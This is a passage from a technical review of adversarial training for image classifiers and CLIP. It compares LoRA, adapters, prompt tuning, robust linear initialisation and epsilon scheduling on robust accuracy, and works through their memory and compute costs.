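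These bounds may miss some collisions, but every collision they count is real, so the true limit may be stricter. They also don't extend to vision transformers, because the search algorithm can't handle attention. A ViT-B condenses 150,528 input values into a final vector of 768, so many different images must share the same features. The MNIST results can't show whether images of different classes do so within a budget of 8/255.

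A frozen extractor can also be nearly useless without any extra collisions. Suppose the extractor above had a second output, the difference between the two pixel values divided by 1,000. A head could then recover both pixels exactly, and the colliding budget would return to 20. But a head that used only the first pixel would need a weight on the second output 1,000 times as large as its weight on the sum. Ordinary training of a linear head might never find these weights. Poor robustness with a frozen backbone therefore doesn't prove that the features have lost the information.

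### How LoRA and prompt tokens escape the bound

The bound applies to a fixed extractor, but LoRA changes the extractor. In the example, the feature has weights (1, 1). A rank-1 update that subtracts 1 from the second weight leaves only the first pixel value. The feature is then 100 for the cat and 140 for the dog, so a collision again requires the full budget of 20.

Prompt tokens at every layer also change the extractor, because they alter how the attention layers process the patches. In both cases, the strict argument still holds for the frozen layers before the first update. If those layers map two attacked images to identical values, no later change can separate them. In a ViT-B with LoRA in every attention block, only the patch embedding comes before the first update. It maps 768 numbers per patch to 768, so it need not discard any information, and the bound barely constrains such a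 network.

The remaining limits are less strict. Ordinary pretraining favours any pattern that predicts the class, including fragile ones that a small perturbation can reverse. The update has to suppress the fragile patterns in the frozen layers and strengthen more stable ones, using few parameters and sometimes few training images. Training may also fail to find a suitable update even if one exists.

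### Six methods on three kinds of backbone

*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest direct test. It compares full adversarial fine-tuning with five smaller updates: adapters, LoRA, ten prompt tokens at every layer, the bias terms alone (the constant offsets in each layer), and a linear head alone. The other methods also trained a new head.

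Each method started from an ordinary ImageNet backbone and from one adversarially pretrained on ImageNet at 4/255. For ViT-B there was also a CLIP backbone, pretrained without adversarial examples on a much larger set of images and captions. Training used seven-step PGD and testing used ten-step PGD, both at 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for ViT-B, from Hua and colleagues' supplement:

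| Method | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, CLIP | CIFAR-10, robust | Caltech-256, ordinary | Caltech-256, CLIP | Caltech-256, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 50.45 | 45.26 | 51.62 | 25.91 | 5.29 | 36.68 |
| Adapters | 29.13 | 28.51 | 52.63 | 10.94 | 6.60 | 46.51 |
| LoRA | 47.68 | 41.01 | 56.28 | 1.07 | 4.86 | 45.16 |
| Bias terms | 31.19 | 32.06 | 52.94 | 16.07 | 4.95 | 47.19 |
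| Prompt tokens | 31.40 | 24.87 | 54.25 | 9.89 | 4.86 | 46.79 |
| Linear head | 0.21 | 0.00 | 35.81 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 48.22 |

The results for Swin-B follow the same pattern:

| Method | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, robust | Caltech-256, ordinary | Caltech-256, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 51.79 | 59.12 | 34.77 | 49.13 |
| Adapters | 32.83 | 55.70 | 10.27 | 52.73 |
| LoRA | 47.67 | 56.88 | 0.28 | 50.25 |
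| Bias terms | 35.02 | 56.94 | 1.44 | 52.43 |
| Prompt tokens | 35.12 | 57.38 | 18.36 | 53.07 |
| Linear head | 1.62 | 37.30 | 0.60 | 54.47 |

With ordinary ImageNet and CLIP backbones, no small update reached 20% robust accuracy on Caltech-256, and linear heads stayed below 2% on both datasets. Full fine-tuning was the most robust method for these backbones except with CLIP on Caltech-256, where adapters led by 1.3 points. Every method did so badly there that the lead means little. Despite its larger pretraining set, CLIP mostly did worse than the ordinary ImageNet backbone.

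The ranking of methods changed with robust backbones. Averaged over the two datasets, LoRA reached 50.72% on ViT-B, compared with 44.15% for full fine-tuning. On Swin-B, prompt tokens did best, with 55.23% to full fine-tuning's 54.13%.

Hua and colleagues conclude that adversarially training a small update can't make a non-robust backbone robust enough. The results for linear heads support this well. On an ordinary ViT-B, the head classified 53.80% of unaltered Caltech-256 images correctly, so the features were informative, but they gave almost no protection against adversarial attacks.

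Fragile features can't explain LoRA's low clean accuracy on Caltech-256, which was only 1.01% on ViT-B and 0.29% on Swin-B. LoRA starts from the unchanged backbone and also trains the head, so it could have matched the linear head's 53.80% by leaving its matrices at their starting values. With the CLIP backbone, LoRA's accuracy was exactly 4.86% with and without the attack, as if the model gave every image the label of one common class.

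Early in adversarial training, a network with no robust features can get a lower loss by ignoring the image than by using fragile features. If it spreads its probability evenly over the 257 classes, its loss is $\ln 257\approx 5.5$ with or without an attack. If it relies on fragile features, an attack may reduce the probability of the correct class to 0.001, which gives a loss of 6.9.

### Why FullLoRA came closer

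These results seem to contradict those of Yuan and colleagues, whose LoRA and FullLoRA models came within a few points of full fine-tuning from an ordinary backbone. But the two groups largely agree on CIFAR-10, where Hua and colleagues' LoRA was 2.8 points behind full fine-tuning on ViT-B and 4.1 behind on Swin-B. They applied LoRA only to the query and value matrices at rank 16, which gives a ViT-B about 590,000 trainable parameters apart from the head. Yuan and colleagues' plain LoRA used rank 32, included the feed-forward matrices, and had eight times as many trainable parameters. Rank and placement therefore seem to matter little on CIFAR-10.

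The disagreement comes from Caltech-256, which Yuan and colleagues did not test. The training set had only 57 images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. A larger LoRA might have done better, but adapters and bias terms learned part of the task on ViT-B, so the number of parameters is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The learning rate is another possible explanation. Hua and colleagues searched for the best rate for each method, which makes their comparison fairer than most, but LoRA's search range went no lower than 0.001. That lowest rate was the best one for LoRA on Caltech-256 in their main experiments, which used a robust Swin-B. When they allowed lower rates for a later variant, the best was 0.0001. LoRA on an ordinary backbone may have needed a lower rate than any they tried. The rate was probably too high here, the opposite of the likely problem in the sparse-training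 comparison described earlier.

### Robust linear initialisation

A model can inherit robustness from a robust backbone without adversarial fine-tuning, but the amount depends on the fine-tuning method. Hua and colleagues measured this by fine-tuning a robust Swin-B on clean images only. On Caltech-256, a linear head kept 47.10% robust accuracy, while full fine-tuning kept 0.16%. Adversarial training raised the linear head's robust accuracy to only 54.47%, so most of its robustness came from pretraining.

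The linear head did much worse on CIFAR-10, probably because the ImageNet features suited the small photographs less well. Hua and colleagues found that clean accuracy predicted the linear head's relative robustness. When an ordinary linear head came close to ordinary full fine-tuning, an adversarially trained head tended to beat full adversarial fine-tuning. The correlation was 0.896, but it rests on only five datasets, and the points are not independent because each of the 51 trained models appears in many pairs.

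These findings led to robust linear initialisation (RoLI), which has two stages:

1. Freeze the robust backbone and adversarially train a linear head on the new task.
2. Keep that head as the starting point and continue adversarial training with the whole network or a small update.

Usually the head starts with random weights. Its first gradients are then largely arbitrary, and full fine-tuning can damage robust features in response. RoLI avoids this. The next table gives averages for a robust Swin-B over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-256, birds and dogs, under ten-step PGD at 8/255:

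| Method | Clean, random head | Clean, RoLI | PGD, random head | PGD, RoLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 76.28 | 84.01 | 40.04 | 46.25 |
| Adapters | 77.94 | 80.00 | 42.43 | 43.34 |
| LoRA | 77.68 | 81.39 | 42.17 | 44.37 |
| Bias terms | 79.07 | 81.09 | 43.74 | 44.20 |

With a well-initialized head, full fine-tuning again performs best. Much of the apparent advantage of small updates on robust backbones therefore arose because a random head hurt full fine-tuning. RoLI raised full fine-tuning from 24.79% to 45.57% on dogs and from 49.13% to 55.42% on Caltech-256, but by less than two points on each of the other datasets.

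On dogs, the second stage added almost nothing. The linear head alone had 45.45% robust accuracy, and clean accuracy was 91.55% with or without the second stage. The dog photographs come from ImageNet, so the backbone had already learned these breeds. LoRA and bias training also ended within 0.03 points of the linear head on Caltech-256.

The ranking is similar under AutoAttack, where full fine-tuning with RoLI averages 57.0% and LoRA averages 53.7%. These averages use a budget of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for the other three. When Hua and colleagues raised the budget on dogs to 8/255, full fine-tuning fell from 73.5% to 30.9%, below LoRA's 38.4%. The backbone had been pretrained at 4/255, which may explain why the inherited robustness didn't extend to larger budgets.

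RoLI takes longer because it runs adversarial training twice. Training the head on clean images takes less compute but, with full fine-tuning, lowers robustness by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on Caltech-256. Neither head solves the problem of a non-robust backbone, because even an adversarially trained linear head on such a backbone has almost no robustness for fine-tuning to start from.

### Raising the budget gradually

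Fragile features are probably not the only obstacle, because full fine-tuning can change every layer and still often fails. Ngnawé and colleagues saw it fail on Aircraft and attribute this to a delay at the start of training. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rises from the first epoch. With adversarial training at a constant perturbation budget of 4/255, validation accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 of 50 on Caltech-256, about epoch 25 on Cars (196 car models) and past epoch 30 on Aircraft. The longer the delay, the lower the final accuracy, with a correlation above 90%.

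Their remedy, epsilon scheduling, starts without an attack and increases the budget gradually. At epoch $t$ the training budget is $\alpha(t)\,\varepsilon$, with

$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[2pt] 1 & t\ge T_2.\end{cases}$$

The schedule sets $T_1=12$ and $T_2=37$, so the network first learns the task from clean images and then has 25 epochs to adjust to increasingly strong attacks. If the final budget is 8/255, the budget at epoch 20 is 8/25 of that, or about 2.6/255.

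Ngnawé and colleagues tested six non-robust backbones on five datasets. The selected results at 4/255 show how much the benefit varies. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network. The robust figures were measured under ten-step AutoPGD.

| Backbone and dataset | Clean, constant | Clean, scheduled | Robust, constant | Robust, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ConvNeXt, Cars | 2.80 | 90.90 | 1.60 | 74.10 |
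| Swin-B, Cars | 60.20 | 84.70 | 29.70 | 43.20 |
| ViT-B, Aircraft | 6.40 | 58.60 | 2.80 | 13.20 |
| ViT-B, Caltech-256 | 68.14 | 78.73 | 41.64 | 41.69 |
| ViT-B, dogs | 56.40 | 70.69 | 19.97 | 15.69 |

The schedule raised clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of backbone and dataset, but in nine of them it gave lower robust accuracy than a constant budget. At 8/255, where training with a constant budget mostly failed, the schedule improved robust accuracy in nearly every case. A few checks with AutoAttack gave similar figures. For example, the accuracy of the scheduled Swin-B on Cars fell only from 43.20% to 42.00%.

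The attack budget needs to increase gradually. When Ngnawé and colleagues trained Swin-B on Cars without an attack for 12 epochs and then switched straight to a budget of 4/255, clean accuracy ended at 1.90%. Increasing the budget steadily from the first epoch to the last gave 82.30%, nearly as good as the full schedule. Using $T_1=5$ and $T_2=25$ instead of the default settings raised robust accuracy by about five points, to 48.60%.

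Some of the failures at a constant budget may be due to poor learning rates. The search for each configuration lasted 30 minutes and selected for clean accuracy, while a single training run took between 15 minutes and an hour. If accuracy hardly changes in the first 20 epochs, a short search gives little basis for choosing a learning rate. Hua and colleagues' results suggest that careful tuning recovers part of the loss. Their ordinary ViT-B, fully fine-tuned on Caltech-256 at a constant 8/255, reached 25.91% robust accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues got 19.52% with constant training and 26.89% with their schedule. The schedule still had much higher clean accuracy, 72.86% against 52.82%. The two groups used different pretrained weights and slightly different attacks.

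Better optimisation doesn't always make up for non-robust pretraining. On Aircraft at 4/255, the non-robust Swin-B trained with the schedule had 73.80% clean and 32.00% robust accuracy. A robust Swin-B trained at a constant budget had similar clean accuracy, 74.00%, but 56.50% robust accuracy. However, when every weight can change, a strong non-robust backbone can sometimes replace a robust one. On Cars, the CLIP ConvNeXt reached 74.10% with the schedule, compared with 68.40% for a robust ConvNeXt pretrained only on ImageNet.

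### Would a schedule help small updates?

Ngnawé and colleagues updated all the weights in their experiments and list LoRA as an open question. Hua and colleagues' results suggest that a schedule might help LoRA on Caltech-256, where its accuracy was near zero even on clean images. This resembles a network that never gets past the initial delay. A few epochs without an attack would probably let LoRA learn the task, and slowly increasing the attack budget might let it keep what it had learned.

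There is less reason to expect a schedule to help adapters and prompt tokens. On an ordinary ViT-B, adapters classified 46.24% of clean Caltech-256 images correctly but only 10.94% under attack, so they had learned part of the task from features that were still fragile. A schedule would probably raise their clean accuracy, but it is less clear that it would improve their robustness. It would help a linear head least, because training the head doesn't change the features.

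A useful experiment would compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on Caltech-256, starting from an ordinary ViT-B and training each with and without the schedule at several learning rates. If LoRA matched full fine-tuning, the main obstacle would have been optimisation. If LoRA reached good clean accuracy but was still far less accurate than full fine-tuning under attack, the frozen features or the size of the update would be the more likely cause.

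### Evidence from 40 backbones

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues, 2025) compared far more backbones but fewer ways of updating them. It paired 40 pretrained backbones with two losses, standard adversarial training and TRADES, and tested the 80 combinations on six small datasets. It adversarially trained each combination at 4/255 in three ways: full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5 epochs, and training only a linear head for 50 epochs. It did not test adapters, prompt tokens or LoRA.

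Robust backbones took the top three places both with a linear head and with five epochs of full fine-tuning. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best robust backbone ranked only ninth, and a ConvNeXt pretrained in the ordinary way on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet, and fine-tuned with TRADES ranked first. Limiting training steps thus favours robust backbones much as limiting parameters does.

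The limits also reduced accuracy substantially. Heuillet and colleagues add up accuracy over the six datasets and five test conditions: clean images, three kinds of adversarial attack, and common distortions such as blur and noise. The best model after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning scored 19.79 out of 30, an average accuracy of 66%. The best linear head averaged about 43%, and the best result after five epochs was an average of about 41%.

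The ninth-place ranking understates what robust pretraining could do. Only five of the 40 backbones were robust, and all five were adversarially pretrained on the smaller ImageNet, while the winner was trained on many more images. The scores also include accuracy on clean and commonly distorted images, so they don't measure resistance to attacks alone.

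## Prompts and low-rank updates for CLIP with few examples

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, trained on about 400 million captioned images so that a matching image and caption get similar vectors. To classify an image, a user encodes a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for every class and picks the class whose vector is closest in direction to the image's. This works for new classes without further training (zero-shot classification), but training on a few labelled images usually improves accuracy.

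Few-shot adaptation typically uses 16 or fewer labelled images per class. Small updates suit this setting because a network with tens of millions of trainable weights can easily memorise a few hundred images and lose what it learned in pretraining. But adversarial training is difficult with so little data. On Caltech-256, LoRA and prompt tokens failed on an ordinary CLIP backbone even with 57 images per class (see the previous section).

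### What each update can change

CLIP gives class $k$ the probability

$$p_k=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(z(x),t_k)/\gamma\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(\cos(z(x),t_j)/\gamma\big)},$$

where $z(x)$ is the image vector, $t_k$ is the text vector of the class and $\gamma$ is a constant.

A trained text prompt replaces the words "a photo of a" with learned vectors, so it changes only $t_k$. A prompt of sixteen 512-dimensional vectors has 8,192 parameters. A visual prompt adds tokens to the image encoder and changes $z(x)$. Some methods train both kinds of prompt, either independently or by computing one from the other. LoRA changes the weight matrices of one or both encoders.

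On an ordinary CLIP model, a text prompt should give almost no robustness. A given perturbation moves $z(x)$ by the same amount regardless of the prompt, and the text vectors act as a linear classifier on the normalised image vector. The prompt therefore can't do better than the best linear head, and Hua and colleagues found that linear heads on ordinary CLIP had less than 1% robust accuracy.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, provide a direct test at a budget of 1/255. They trained several kinds of prompt adversarially on a frozen CLIP model and measured accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over ImageNet and ten other datasets:

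| Trained prompts | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Text | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Visual | 16.3 | 10.5 |
| Both, one computed from the other | 15.6 | 11.0 |
| Both, independent | 17.2 | 11.0 |

Adding text prompts to visual ones gained at most a point. (The number after the slash is the width of an image patch in pixels.)

### Prompt tuning on an encoder that is already robust

Mao and colleagues began research on adversarial prompts for CLIP in 2023, examining both visual prompts and full fine-tuning. Their adversarially fine-tuned image encoder, TeCoA, became a common starting point for later methods. Adversarial prompt tuning (APT), introduced in 2024, trains a text prompt on attacked images. Few-shot adversarial prompt learning (FAP), from the same year, trains prompts in both encoders and keeps the model's treatment of clean and attacked images consistent.

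APT's benchmark uses TeCoA as its default backbone, so its results don't show that a text prompt can protect an ordinary model. *Learning What Not to Learn* re-ran APT and FAP starting from TeCoA, with a ViT-B/32, 16 images per class and a budget of 4/255. Averaged over 11 datasets, TeCoA had 14.6% robust accuracy under 100-step PGD before any prompt training, which is more than half of the 27.4% reached with APT. FAP reached 28.0%. APT also raised clean accuracy from 44.5% to 58.6%.

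One result in the same paper seems to contradict this. APT reached 35.40% robust accuracy at 4/255 with OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, although the paper mentions no adversarial fine-tuning of that model. This is hard to reconcile with the near-zero accuracy that Wang and colleagues measured for text prompts at 1/255. The OpenCLIP model had probably already been made robust, since APT reached almost the same accuracy, 35.54%, with FARE, another adversarially fine-tuned encoder.

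### AdvCLIP-LoRA

Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, start from ordinary CLIP. Their method, AdvCLIP-LoRA, adds LoRA matrices of rank 2 to all weight matrices in both encoders, roughly 550,000 trainable parameters in a ViT-B model. Each training iteration has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of $M$ labelled images $\xi_i$.
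2. Update the perturbation $\delta$ to raise the average loss on the batch, and project it back into the budget.
3. Update $A$ and $B$ to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

The perturbation update is

$$\delta\leftarrow\mathcal P_\Delta(\delta+\eta\,g),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\mathcal P_\Delta$ is the projection and $g$ is the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to $\delta$. The loss on one image is $F(W,\delta;\xi)$, with weights $W=W_0+BA$. In the experiments, the second step repeats $\tau$ times, with $\tau$ between 1 and 10.

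As written, the algorithm applies one perturbation to the whole batch and carries it over to the next. Standard adversarial training computes a separate perturbation for every image. A shared one is a weaker attack, because

$$\max_\delta \mathbb E\big[F(W,\delta;\xi)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb E\big[\max_\delta F(W,\delta;\xi)\big].$$

For example, suppose two images each have a loss of 0.1 when clean and 3.0 under their own worst perturbation, and that perturbation doesn't change the other image's loss. The average loss is 3.0 if each image gets its own perturbation, but 1.55 if both get the same one. The code may compute a separate perturbation for each image, which would make the good results below less surprising.

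### What the convergence theorem assumes

Ghiasvand and colleagues prove that AdvCLIP-LoRA reaches a point where the gradient of the worst-case loss $\max_\delta f(W,\delta)$ has length at most $\epsilon$ (a tolerance, not the perturbation budget). This takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ iterations and $1/\epsilon^4$ gradient computations. A small gradient means training has nearly stopped making progress, which can happen while the loss is still high. The theorem also covers only one perturbation update per iteration, but the most robust models used several.

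Its main assumption is that the loss $f$ is strongly concave in the perturbation, meaning that it curves downward in every direction like the top of a hill. This is implausible for a model that needs defending. If the budget allows $\delta$, it also allows $-\delta$, and concavity then requires

$$f(0)\ge\tfrac12\big(f(\delta)+f(-\delta)\big).$$

Cross-entropy loss is never negative, so $f(\delta)\le 2f(0)$. A perturbation could then at most double the clean loss, so a model with a low clean loss would already be robust.

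### Results with 1, 4 and 16 images per class

The tests used eight datasets: ImageNet, Caltech101 (everyday objects) and six others covering textures, food, pets, flowers, scenes and human actions. Training used a perturbation budget of 10, presumably on the 0–255 scale. The test attacks were FGSM with a budget of 10 and PGD-20 with a budget of only 2, so PGD accuracy is often higher than FGSM accuracy. The table averages the published ViT-B/16 results over the eight datasets, and its "Ordinary" label refers to LoRA trained on clean images.

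| Images per class | Clean, ordinary | Clean, τ = 1 | Clean, τ = 6 | PGD, ordinary | PGD, τ = 1 | PGD, τ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1 | 70.9 | 63.2 | 8.3 | 13.3 | 20.1 |
| 4 | 81.2 | 79.3 | 79.6 | 8.9 | 35.5 | 59.8 |
| 16 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 10.0 | 39.0 | 67.0 |

The method needs more than one image per class. With one image, six perturbation updates lowered clean accuracy by 15 points and raised robust accuracy by 12. With 16 images, they lowered clean accuracy by about one point and raised robust accuracy by 57. On textures, training with one image per class hardly helped, giving 3.17% accuracy under PGD compared with 3.11% for ordinary LoRA.

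The 16-image results are surprisingly good. On ImageNet with $\tau=10$, AdvCLIP-LoRA had 57.56% accuracy under PGD at 2/255. In *Learning What Not to Learn*, TeCoA had 41% and 44% on two separate sets of ImageNet classes at 1/255, even though it adversarially fine-tunes the whole image encoder. TeCoA used larger patches and was tested with a longer attack, but these differences may not explain the gap. The main experiments with AdvCLIP-LoRA used only FGSM and PGD, so an AutoAttack result would be valuable.

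The comparison with prompt tuning is weaker evidence. Ghiasvand and colleagues report that AdvCLIP-LoRA consistently outperforms APT, FAP and similar methods with 16 images per class, but they took the prompt-tuning figures from another paper. They also note that adversarial prompt tuning sometimes has lower clean accuracy than zero-shot CLIP. If those baselines used a TeCoA encoder, much of that loss came from the encoder rather than the prompts. The abstract of the 2026 conference version, also titled *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, claims higher robustness than prompt tuning on unseen classes and new datasets too.

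### Robustness on unseen classes

Adversarial prompt tuning can damage CLIP's ability to classify objects it was never specifically trained to recognise. *Learning What Not to Learn* divided each dataset's classes into two groups, trained prompts on one and tested them on both. As training went on, the loss on attacked images stayed stable for the seen classes but rose for the unseen ones. This happened at several learning rates and with training runs of 50 to 200 epochs.

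The paper attributes the problem to shortcuts, features that help with attacked images of the seen classes but don't transfer to unseen ones. It illustrates this with points that have two features. The seen classes are centred on (1.5, 3) and (−1.5, −3), so the second feature separates them more widely and the prompt relies mainly on it. The unseen classes are centred on (1.5, −3) and (−1.5, 3), so only the first feature still indicates the correct class, and robust accuracy drops to 0%.

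The proposed remedy, also called ADAPT but unrelated to the method of Eskandar and colleagues, trains decoy prompts to absorb the shortcuts:

1. Attack the training images through the model with the target prompt, the one that users will keep.
2. Pick one of two decoy prompts at random. Train it to classify the attacked images while pushing its text vectors away from those of a handwritten prompt.
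3. Train the target prompt on the same images, keeping its text vectors close to the handwritten ones and roughly at right angles to the decoy's.

The target prompt's loss is

$$L_{CE}+30\,\lVert t-t_H\rVert_1+0.05\,\cos^2(\bar t,\bar t_d),$$

where $t$ and $t_H$ are the text vectors of the target and handwritten prompts, and $\bar t$ and $\bar t_d$ are the averages over all classes for the target and the decoy. After training, the user discards the decoys. A variant trains prompts in both encoders.

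All the methods below start from TeCoA, and the figures are averages over 11 datasets:

| Method | Seen, PGD at 4/255 | Unseen, clean | Unseen, PGD at 4/255 | Unseen, PGD at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, no prompt training | 14.62 | 42.16 | 16.14 | 41.64 |
| APT | 27.40 | 30.13 | 10.96 | 31.68 |
| Decoys, text prompt | 27.48 | 38.98 | 15.65 | 38.03 |
| FAP | 27.96 | 39.77 | 16.17 | 43.34 |
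| Decoys, both encoders | 28.52 | 41.39 | 17.76 | 45.89 |

The clean column is from the experiments at 4/255. APT's robust accuracy on unseen classes was about a third lower than TeCoA's. The drop was larger on satellite images, from 22.36% to 5.33%. Decoys recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the text-prompt version was still slightly worse on unseen classes than TeCoA without prompt training. The version with prompts in both encoders did better, though it led TeCoA by only 0.6 points under AutoAttack over ten datasets (13.79% against 13.18%).

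The decoys account for about half of the gain in robustness over APT. They affect the target prompt only through the last term of its loss, and removing that term lowered robust accuracy on unseen classes to 13.16%. The decoys therefore contributed 2.5 points of the gain, and keeping the target prompt close to the handwritten one contributed the other 2.2. Most of the recovery in clean accuracy came from the handwritten prompt alone.

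Training on more classes also seems to reduce the problem. When prompts were trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested on ten other datasets, APT's robust accuracy was 11.70%, slightly above TeCoA's 10.85%, and adding decoys raised it only to 11.72%. Training time may also matter, since FAP and the two-encoder version of the decoy method trained for only 10 epochs, while the text-prompt methods trained for up to 200.

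### Prompts tuned on each test image

TAME avoids training on the new task altogether by adjusting the prompts separately for every test image. It starts with five pairs of text and visual prompts that were adversarially trained on ImageNet, and a small network mixes them according to the image. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Make 255 randomly cropped and flipped copies of the image.
2. From these and the original, keep the 10% on which the model is most confident.
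3. Take one gradient step on the prompts and the mixing network, to make the average prediction more confident and bring the encoder's internal features closer to statistics recorded on ImageNet.
4. Classify the image, then reset the prompts.

The statistics come from both clean and attacked ImageNet images. Matching them improves robustness more than the confidence objective does. On ImageNet, accuracy under PGD was 25.31% without the gradient step, 30.46% with the confidence objective alone, 57.63% with statistics matching alone and 61.70% with both. Accuracy fell to 0.14% when the prompts carried over from one image to the next instead of being reset.

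Wang and colleagues report 63.4% clean accuracy and 54.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255, averaged over 11 datasets with a ViT-B/16. The AutoAttack result is 37 points higher than that of the best fixed prompts in the first table. An earlier version with a single prompt reached 53.8%, so the mixture of prompts adds little under this attack. At 4/255, accuracy under PGD was 18.3% with one gradient step and 28.8% with four.

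These figures probably overstate TAME's robustness, because the attacks alter the image before the prompts adapt to it. An attacker who knows about the adaptation could search for changes that survive it. TAME's accuracy was also lower under PGD (51.6%) than under AutoAttack, the same reversal that DiffPure showed.

### Language models behind a fragile image encoder

Many multimodal chat models use CLIP's image encoder to convert a picture into vectors for a language model. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) applied adversarial training to LLaVA-1.5 with a seven-billion-parameter language model. They say training updates the language model and the projection layer that connects it to the image encoder.

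With an ordinary CLIP encoder, this training made the model worse on clean and attacked images. With an encoder that was already robust, it improved accuracy on questions about attacked images by 4.3 points and caption quality by 1.9 points on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions. Too few trainable parameters can't explain the failure with ordinary CLIP. The failure resembles that of text prompts and linear heads, which also act after the attack has distorted the image vector.

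Replacing the encoder had a larger effect than adversarially training the rest of the model. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA in the usual way, but with encoders that had been adversarially pretrained on very large image-caption datasets. Compared with robust encoders constrained to stay close to CLIP's original features, these encoders raised question-answering accuracy under strong attacks by 11.7 points and CIDEr by 28. Encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet transferred less well in a preliminary test, so the pretraining data also matter.

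## What small updates save in parameters, memory and time

Small updates to a non-robust backbone usually give up some robustness, so their appeal depends largely on what they save. Training few parameters greatly reduces the storage for each task and the memory for gradients and optimiser state. It saves much less activation memory, which holds the intermediate results of the forward pass, and hardly any computing time.

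The examples below use a ViT-B with 85.2 million weights and LoRA at rank 32 with 4.72 million parameters, at four bytes per number.

### Storage per task

Eskandar and colleagues argue for prompt tokens using the example of a hundred tasks that share one backbone. The table shows the calculation for several methods, excluding the small classification heads.

| Method | Per task | 100 tasks, with backbone |
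|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 341 MB | 34.1 GB |
| SAFT | 23 MB | 2.6 GB |
| LoRA | 19 MB | 2.2 GB |
| ADAPT | 3 MB | 0.7 GB |

SAFT trains fewer parameters than LoRA but takes slightly more space, because its file also includes a record of which weights changed. The table includes one bit per backbone weight for this record, which compression could reduce.

A server that keeps one backbone in memory and switches between tasks has to leave the LoRA matrices unmerged, which adds some computation for every image. Merging them removes this overhead, but each merged network then takes the full 341 megabytes. Either way, inference takes far less computation than with a diffusion denoiser.

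### Gradients and optimiser state

Full fine-tuning stores a gradient for every weight. The optimiser stores one more number per weight if it is stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, or two more if it is Adam. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that vision transformers need SGD for adversarial training, so the relevant figure is often one.

With SGD and momentum, the weights, gradients and optimiser state of a ViT-B take up 0.95 GiB in full fine-tuning and 0.37 GiB with LoRA. With Adam, they take up 1.27 and 0.39 GiB.

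SAFT saves less by this count. For $N$ weights, a trainable fraction $\rho$ and $k$ optimiser numbers per trained weight, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* gives an upper limit of

$$8N + 4k\rho N \ \text{bytes}.$$

The first term covers the weights and a temporary gradient for each weight, because the backward pass still computes every gradient before discarding most of them. The limit for ViT-B is 0.65 GiB with SGD and 0.66 GiB with Adam.

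SAFT also needs an initial epoch of adversarial training to choose which weights to update. If that epoch updates the whole network, as the method's description suggests, it needs as much memory as full fine-tuning, plus memory to store a score for every weight. A GPU with too little memory for full adversarial fine-tuning might then be unable to run this first epoch.

### Activation memory

Consider a linear layer $y = Wx$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. The backward pass computes two things:

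$$\nabla_x L = W^{\top} g, \qquad \nabla_W L = g\,x^{\top}.$$

In a linear layer, only the weight gradient needs the stored input $x$, so a completely frozen layer can discard it. LoRA needs $x$ again because the gradient for its matrix $A$ is $B^{\top} g\,x^{\top}$, where $g$ is the gradient at the layer's output. Nonlinear steps such as attention and normalisation also need stored values, even when all their parameters are frozen.

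By a rough count, training ViT-B stores about 17 vectors of 768 numbers per token in each layer. Seven of these are inputs to linear layers, which prompt tuning doesn't need to store when the network is frozen, so it could save about 40% of the total. LoRA in the usual five matrices needs six of the seven, so it saves only about 6%.

The SAFT experiments on CIFAR-10 used 65 tokens per image (64 patches and a class token). Their timings imply batches of 128 images, since 40 epochs at 1.118 seconds per step took 4.86 hours. With batches of this size, the activations should take about 4.9 GiB, several times as much as the weights, gradients and optimiser state combined.

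Measured peak memory use on an RTX 4090 was 6.55 GiB for full fine-tuning, 6.13 GiB for LoRA and 5.58 GiB for SAFT. LoRA saved 0.42 GiB, less than the 0.58 GiB expected from its smaller gradients and optimiser state, probably because its extra branches also store activations. SAFT saved 0.97 GiB, but the formula accounts for only 0.31 GiB of this, or 0.61 GiB if the software frees the temporary gradients early. The rest may come from sources such as temporary buffers.

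Processing each batch in two halves and adding up the gradients would be simpler than either method and save more memory. It would cut activation memory by about 2.4 GiB without changing the update.

### Counting the passes in PGD-10

Every attack step takes a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, no matter which parameters are being trained. With PGD-10, each training step consists of ten attack steps and one update.

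Let a forward pass cost one unit. The backward pass then costs about one unit for the gradients that travel back through the layers and another for the gradients of the weights. The attack needs only the first kind, but a simple implementation may compute both and discard the second. The costs per training step are then as follows:

| | Full fine-tuning | Small update near the input |
|---|---|---|
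| Attack also computes weight gradients | 11 × 3 = 33 | 11 × 2 = 22 |
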